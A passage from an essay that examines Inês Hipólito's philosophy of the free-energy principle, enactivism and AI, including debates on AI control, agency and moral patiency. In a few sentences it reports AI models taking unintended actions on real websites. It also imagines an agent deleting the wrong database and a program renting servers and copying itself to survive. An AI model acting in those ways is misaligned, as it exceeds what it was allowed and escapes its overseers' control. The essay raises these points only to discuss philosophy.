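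2. The middle level takes those estimates as its own data and controls attention, meaning how much weight the system gives to different evidence.
3. The top level keeps track of where attention is directed.

A language model would then turn the result into ordinary sentences. For example, a delivery robot that took a longer route might report that it had given more weight to its camera than to its map.

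Albarracin and colleagues did not build or test this system. As proof of concept, they cite a 2019 model by Ryan Smith and colleagues that could report on its own emotional states. That model gives some support for self-report, but it doesn't show that the reports would be accurate or useful in a large system. The language model is a particular worry because, as they acknowledge, it is itself a black box. It could give a fluent explanation that doesn't match what the lower levels did. Scaling up the system is also a concern. Paul and colleagues, who favour active inference, wrote a month later that its computational demands and the difficulty of specifying goals limited its use in complex environments. They proposed remedies for both problems, but demonstrated them only in grid worlds, which are simple simulated mazes made of squares.

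The proposal is more consistent with Hipólito's philosophy than it looks. Engineers would write the generative model into the machine, so the machine really would have one, just as a calculator computes. She can accept this and still deny that brains contain anything similar.

### A theory of everything that settles nothing?

In *A Simple Theory of Every 'Thing'*, Hipólito (2019) argued that the free-energy principle is the simplest principle in natural science. She drew on Karl Friston's monograph from the same year, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*. She took her standard of simplicity from a problem that the mathematician David Hilbert left in a notebook, which asks for a criterion for the simplest proof of a theorem. She reasoned that we should judge a principle by its simplicity because nobody can falsify it, and that this one unifies everything from particles to minds.

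The comparison with Hilbert is strained, because he wanted to compare proofs of the same theorem, whereas Hipólito is praising one principle for its breadth. And if the principle describes a rock as well as it describes a brain, it can't by itself explain what the brain has that the rock lacks.

Even in this paper she is cautious about boundaries. Jakob Hohwy had used Markov blankets to support his view that the mind is shut off from the world. Hipólito replies that a blanket is a statistical way of picking out states, "not a metaphysical insulation", and that the choice of scale depends on the inquiry.

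She developed this caution with the philosopher Thomas van Es. In *Living models or life modelled?* (2020), van Es had argued that only scientists, not organisms, use the models in Friston's theory. This is instrumentalism, the view that a scientific model is a useful tool whose parts need not exist in the thing modelled. Van Es and Hipólito then called the realist alternative "unwarranted and conceptually incoherent" in *Free-Energy Principle, Computationalism and Realism* (2020).

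They then turned to Markov blankets. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues had distinguished "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, summarises their complaint as being that philosophers tend to assume the formal tool can justify strong metaphysical claims. Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Free-energy pragmatics*, responded that we should stop expecting the free energy principle to show what objectively exists, and that modelling needs empirical testing alongside it.

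The pair also applied their view to social life. Some philosophers combine enactivism with an active inference version of "theory of mind", the idea that we understand people by attributing mental states to them. According to the PhilPeople abstract of their 2022 paper, Hipólito and van Es reject this combination because it brings back the representations that enactivists meant to avoid. They prefer to describe social understanding as a dynamic process. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs can adjust to each other's pull without forming hypotheses about each other's beliefs.

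Instrumentalism removes the outright contradiction, because a tool can be useful for describing particles, cells and brains without revealing what any of them is made of. But in her 2019 paper, Hipólito calls the principle an "explanation for all the systems", and a tool that fits everything may describe these systems without explaining them.

Instrumentalism also weakens her case about skill, especially the philosophical argument against motor commands. If active inference can use predictions without implying that brains contain them, optimal control theory can use motor commands in the same way. The choice between the theories would then depend on physiology and on which one models movement better. Hipólito and colleagues cite physiological evidence, including work on reflexes.

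Some of her colleagues think she and van Es gave up on realism too early. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, argue that a model can fail to match its target literally and still represent something true about it. A map of the London Underground, for example, shows the stations in the right order even though its distances are wrong. This seems correct, so instrumentalists need to say which features of these models don't correspond to anything, and why.

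### Critics of active inference

Enactivists have their own reasons to distrust the free energy principle. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that people who call the two approaches natural partners misread enactivism. They emphasise autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself, and the difference between a system's organisation and its structure at a given time. A Markov blanket shows where statistical dependencies run, but not whether the system made its own boundary, which is what matters most to an enactivist. Hipólito and her co-authors claimed only that their account of the brain is "consistent with" the enactive view. The criticism may not refute that claim, but consistency alone gives an enactivist little reason to adopt the principle.

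Other critics doubt that the free energy principle is useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* that the human cortex has a generative model and learns from its prediction errors. But he says every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the principle. *A reply to Byrnes on the free energy principle* offers a counterexample in DishBrain, an experiment in which cultured neurons connected to a simulated game of Pong showed apparent learning within five minutes. The researchers drew on active inference to design it. That shows the theory can suggest good experiments, though the neurons' improvement may have other explanations.

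The most damaging criticism for Hipólito concerns relevance. A cook who smells burning checks the pan and ignores the colour of the tiles, the day of the week and nearly everything else she knows. Cognitive scientists call the problem of explaining how she does this the frame problem, and some supporters of active inference say they have solved it. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that their accounts fail, and that every other framework in cognitive science has failed too. The example of the draught shows the difficulty, because someone had decided that the window mattered before any calculation began. Hipólito and colleagues face the same difficulty in their paper on skill, where they describe skilled movement as smooth adaptation to "the salient aspects of a situation" but don't explain how a body comes to treat those aspects as salient.

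## What does she say AI is, and can it be an agent?

Hipólito argues that AI is a product of human culture and so is not morally neutral. After her 2023 talk at Macquarie, she returned to the subject in a 2024 talk at the University of Sydney, also called "The Human Roots of AI", and in a commentary on *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider's book about how advanced AI might affect people's sense of who they are.

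Hipólito argues against a view she calls realism about AI. In *The Human Roots of Artificial Intelligence*, Hipólito (2024) illustrates it with an imaginary AI system that people discover instead of building. The system exists in an abstract realm whether or not anyone thinks of it, as some philosophers believe numbers do, so nobody could be responsible for what it did. Actual AI has designers, who bring their own experiences and biases to it, and Hipólito says that calling AI neutral lets them avoid responsibility for the results. In the abstract for the Sydney talk, which Cox (2024) circulated in *University of Sydney Philosophy Seminar Series, Inês Hipólito, (Macquarie University)*, she adds that AI's bias towards Western perspectives risks neglecting other systems of knowledge.

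Hardly anyone thinks AI is like a number. Denying it implies that AI has makers whose choices we can criticise, but not that AI can't act for itself. A border collie's body and temperament are also products of human culture, because shepherds bred dogs for what they wanted, but the collie is still an agent when it runs after a sheep. The abstract of the Macquarie talk, which Fabry circulated, has a weaker argument, that we should reject the neutral view because it is a deceptive way of deflecting responsibility, but a belief can be convenient for a company and still be true.

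### Robots and neural networks

Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied her view to gender in robot design. They mean that designing AI is something a culture does, though the title suggests a machine that is itself an enactive agent. Hipólito, who drafted this part, starts from Wittgenstein's idea that a word such as "woman" gets its meaning from how a community uses it. Technology depends on a community in a similar way. Someone has to decide which problems deserve a solution, so values shape the technology before anyone writes code. One result was that Apple's assistant Siri used to answer a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could".

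The paper is mainly theoretical, but it describes experiments by Katie Winkle and others. They made videos in which a robot with a woman's appearance encourages students to study robotics, and a young man tells it that girls should be in the kitchen. Depending on the version, the robot declines to respond, gives a reasoned answer or insults him back. Girls at Swedish high schools found the robot that gave a reasoned answer more credible, while boys rated all three about the same. A later study found the same preference among adults in Sweden, Japan and the United States, regardless of gender.

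Hipólito and her co-authors end with four ethical requirements for AI: explainability, fairness, transparency and auditability. They add practical advice, such as testing for bias and building diverse teams. The advice is sensible, but one can accept it without accepting enactivism. Their recommendation to make robots gender-neutral also fits poorly with Winkle's videos, where the robot breaks a norm because it looks like a woman.

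*Rejecting Cognitivism* (Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito, 2023) examines what happens inside AI rather than how people design it. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Researchers often say that a network that classifies images learns to represent edges in its early layers and larger shapes in later ones. Beckmann and colleagues contrast a Turing machine, whose builder decides what each symbol stands for, with a neural network, where nobody decides what the inner units stand for. Engineers sometimes extract the activity of one layer, use it for another task and call it a representation, but Beckmann and colleagues argue that it is then a representation for the engineer.

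Beckmann and colleagues propose instead to compare networks with careful descriptions of experience, a method they call computational phenomenology. One of their examples comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who discussed an experiment in which someone looks at a room through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes the room suddenly looks upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that objects in the scene, particularly faces, anchor this shift. RotNet, a network trained to detect how far a picture has been rotated, also relies heavily on faces. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that training is rather like forming a habit, because past examples change how the network responds to the next one without the network storing a copy of each.

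The comparison is suggestive, but their case against representation applies mainly to symbols of the kind a Turing machine uses. A component of a network could work like a map even if nobody had given it a meaning. The published version, *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, is more cautious. In its abstract on PhilPeople, the authors "propose an alternative" to the usual interpretation, whereas in the preprint they "reject" it. Even in the preprint, they allow engineers to keep using the representational framework for some tasks.

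### Who controls AI?

If AI is a human product, the fear that it is escaping human control may be a misunderstanding. Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, argue that it largely is. They classify views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it is value-free or carries values, which gives four positions:

| | People can control AI | People cannot control AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is value-free** | Instrumentalism: AI is a tool for whatever ends its users have | Determinism: AI advances by its own logic and society adapts |
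| **AI carries values** | Critical theory: AI has values built in, and people could choose others | Substantialism: AI brings a whole way of life with it, which nobody can steer |

The grid closely matches an older one about technology in general, from which the table's explanations are adapted. In his lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, Feenberg (2003) used the same two axes and almost the same four names, with "substantivism" for "substantialism". He illustrated instrumentalism with the American slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". To explain substantivism, he asked whether technology is more like money, which seems to serve any way of life, or like a religion, which commits its followers to a particular one.

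The abstract of *Beyond control* calls the framework "novel", a word that Hipólito and Podosky did not use in the abstract of their earlier preprint. The application to AI may be new, but the grid is more than twenty years old. Abstracts rarely have room to credit sources, so calling the framework novel doesn't show that they overlooked Feenberg.

Hipólito and Podosky choose critical theory. In their view, AI seems out of control because of how power works in society, and the danger comes from the people who control it, whose motives may not match the public interest. Suppose a bank's software keeps refusing loans to people from poor suburbs. The bank may say the algorithm decided, but the bank could change the algorithm.

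This is a good account of the bank, but "control" can mean two things. Feenberg asked whether people are free to decide how technology develops, while people who worry about runaway AI usually ask whether anyone can get a running system to do what they intend. A company could have complete control in Feenberg's sense and still lack the other kind. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that the company did not intend, with minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. Hipólito and Podosky can still hold Anthropic responsible, because it built Claude and chose where to run it, but bad motives don't directly explain an action that nobody intended.

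### Is a coding agent less of an agent than a bacterium?

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) conclude that current AI systems lack even the most basic form of agency. They kept this conclusion in the published chapter, *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* (2026).

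Formosa and colleagues define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to an environment. A bacterium has this capacity because it moves towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, and constantly adjusts its internal processes to stay alive, probably without any awareness. They borrow three criteria from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. An agent must sense and respond to its surroundings, act without constant direction from outside, and change its behaviour through experience.

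Autonomous agency requires much more. Autonomous agents set their own goals, have a decent range of options, and can examine and revise the values they act on. Those values must be their own, not the result of manipulation or oppression. Formosa and colleagues use Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but his options are too poor for him to direct his own life. A self-driving car has only "machine autonomy", which means it can find its way without a driver, unlike a remote-controlled toy.

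Formosa and colleagues have a fairly strong case that today's systems lack autonomous agency. A language model can produce the sentence "I respect myself" without having any self-respect, and its values come from training that it had no chance to assess. They compare the model to a person who grew up under severe oppression. But nobody chooses their upbringing, so what matters is whether the person can criticise it later. Language models can produce criticisms of their training too. Formosa and colleagues would say that this isn't real reflection, but they don't explain how we could tell.

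Their denial of basic agency is harder to accept. They say that AI systems follow pre-programmed objectives, can't learn from experience as it happens, and are "static" and "fundamentally reactive". But a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, seems to meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria. If someone asks it to find out why a website keeps crashing, it reads the error logs, changes some code, runs a test, sees the test fail and tries another explanation, perhaps for hours without further instructions. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so "static" is partly right, but its record of earlier attempts changes what it does next. A bacterium has a far shorter memory, which it uses to find food by comparing the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a few seconds ago.

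AI systems can also take on increasingly long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had earlier found that the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, with length measured by the time people need to do them. The new tests include far longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. A system that pursues one goal through a long task and corrects its own mistakes is doing more than reacting to a prompt.

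The models did less well at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gives some support to the claim that AI systems lack the more demanding kind of autonomy, which involves deciding what is worth doing, but it doesn't show that they lack basic agency, because bacteria count as basic agents and can't design tests either.

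The point about pre-programmed objectives has a similar problem. Evolution gave the bacterium its tendency to seek food, and the bacterium can't decide to pursue something else. If basic agents had to define their own objectives, as Formosa and colleagues sometimes suggest, bacteria wouldn't qualify.

### Performance and staying alive

An enactivist can reply that agency depends on whether the outcome matters to the system, not on how well the system performs. A bacterium turns food into its own membrane and internal machinery, and it dies if it stops, so finding food matters to it. A coding agent loses nothing if it fails to repair the website, because other people keep its servers running and the model stays the same either way.

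This argument is better than the one about static systems because it would still work if models could run for a year and learn continuously. Formosa and colleagues could make it, since they describe an agent as something that avoids states "that threaten its self-maintenance" and add that agents need bodies engaged with an environment. But much of their case rests on limits that engineers may remove.

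Another problem with the argument is that it brings the meaning of "basic agency" close to that of "life". Enactivists can use the word this way, but then we can infer little about what a machine might do from its lack of agency. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database does the same damage whether or not anything was at stake for it. It is also unclear whether only living things could maintain themselves. A program might, for example, earn money online, rent its own servers and copy itself elsewhere when one fails. Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility of artificial basic agents without consciousness. An enactivist might still object that this program would buy its parts, whereas a bacterium makes them.

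Others think that language models should change the theory. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* concerns what enactivists call sense-making, the way things have meaning from a living being's point of view. Enactivists had long supposed that a system without such a point of view could not use language competently. Language models now use language competently, so either they make sense of things without a living body, or competent language doesn't require sense-making. The paper takes the first option and treats language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological kind of body. It rejects the second because that would undermine the enactivist claim that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. If a machine can talk well without any experience, perhaps experience contributes nothing to how people talk.

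The second option is less damaging to enactivists than that. Two systems can get the same result in different ways. Calculators multiply correctly without understanding quantity, but a child's understanding of quantity is still useful to the child. Enactivists would, however, have to stop predicting that machines will fail at some task because they lack bodies or experience. The prediction about language was wrong, and a theory that makes no such predictions is harder to test.

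Hipólito has written little about whether language models understand language. PhilPeople's list of her publications up to 2024 has no paper on the subject. Beckmann and colleagues come closest, in a short discussion of concepts. They point out that someone who has never seen a platypus can know that it is a mammal. Having a concept partly involves being able to draw such inferences, and they suggest that models that learn to predict missing words capture this part. They don't say that such a model understands the word "platypus".

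In a few sentences on the matter, Formosa and colleagues call it circular to suppose that more data and computing power will produce understanding, and they cite Floridi's view that ChatGPT shows "agency without intelligence". The citation is odd because Floridi attributes to ChatGPT the agency that they deny.

Her philosophy could support either answer. If words get their meaning from their use in a community, then a system that millions of people talk to, argue with and correct might seem to have joined the practice of using language. But Hipólito also thinks that people learn a practice with their bodies, over years of living among others, which no language model has done.

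### A moral agent that nobody could wrong

Formosa and colleagues are more open-minded about moral agency, though only for future machines. A moral agent is a being that others can justifiably hold responsible for what it does. A bear that steals food from campers is a conscious agent, but nobody blames it. What they call the standard view, taken from Kenneth Himma, is that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, and that both abilities depend on consciousness. They ask what would follow if a machine could deliberate without being conscious.

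To explain what such a machine would be like, they use James Moor's four levels of ethical machine. Their example, from earlier work by Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, is a toaster:

1. A plain toaster that gets too hot can burn someone, so it has an ethical impact.
2. A toaster with a warning light has ethics built in, because its designer wanted to prevent burns.
3. An explicit ethical agent would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people.
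4. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Neither of the first two toasters is a moral agent. A toaster at the third level would still be very limited, since it could only make toast and switch a light on or off. Formosa and colleagues think a non-conscious machine might count as a limited moral agent if it could weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new situations.

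Present-day AI agents are hard to place on this scale. Suppose an agent is told to free up disk space and finds that the largest folder holds a clinic's only copy of its patient records. It writes that deleting them could harm patients, and stops. Its caution came from training, much as the warning light came from a designer. But nobody wrote a rule about this folder, and the agent gave a moral reason before it stopped, which looks more like the third level. Formosa and colleagues warn that apparent moral reasoning may be only sophisticated pattern matching, but they don't offer a test to tell the two apart.

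They see most promise in a hybrid design, an idea from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in which a machine learns from examples while ethical principles filter what it learns. Developers already train some language models on a mixture of examples and written principles, so such a machine may not be far off.

Whether we would owe such a machine anything depends on whether it is a moral patient, a being to which others can owe moral duties. The bear is a moral patient, since it would be wrong to torture it for fun. Philosophers therefore accept that something can be a moral patient without being a moral agent, but they usually assume that every moral agent is also a patient. Floridi and Sanders called the idea of an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such an agent.

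Formosa and colleagues disagree. They suggest that a moral patient must be able to register consciously that its interests are being served or frustrated, but needn't have pleasant or unpleasant feelings. A Vulcan, one of the unemotional aliens from *Star Trek*, could still be aware that its plans had failed. A non-conscious machine couldn't be aware of anything, so people could damage it but not wrong it. If it were a moral agent, it would have duties to others, but nobody would have duties to it.

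The paper says that it is only exploring what follows if moral agency doesn't require consciousness, and that the link between consciousness and moral patiency needs more defence than it gives. It mentions ecosystems as one difficulty, since some people think we have duties to them.

A more serious problem is that they sometimes credit the machine with only "the appearance of" moral deliberation. Their argument works only if the deliberation is genuine, because something that only appears to be a moral agent is not a counterexample to the claim that all moral agents are moral patients. Their own suspicion of pattern matching makes it harder to believe that the machine really deliberates.

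They also consider the precautionary view, which they associate with John Danaher, that we should be wary of dismissing machines that behave like moral patients. They reply that we might have practical reasons to treat such machines well, but that without consciousness the machines still wouldn't be moral patients. That is true if we accept their account of moral patiency, but it doesn't address the reason for caution, which is that we may not know whether a machine is conscious.
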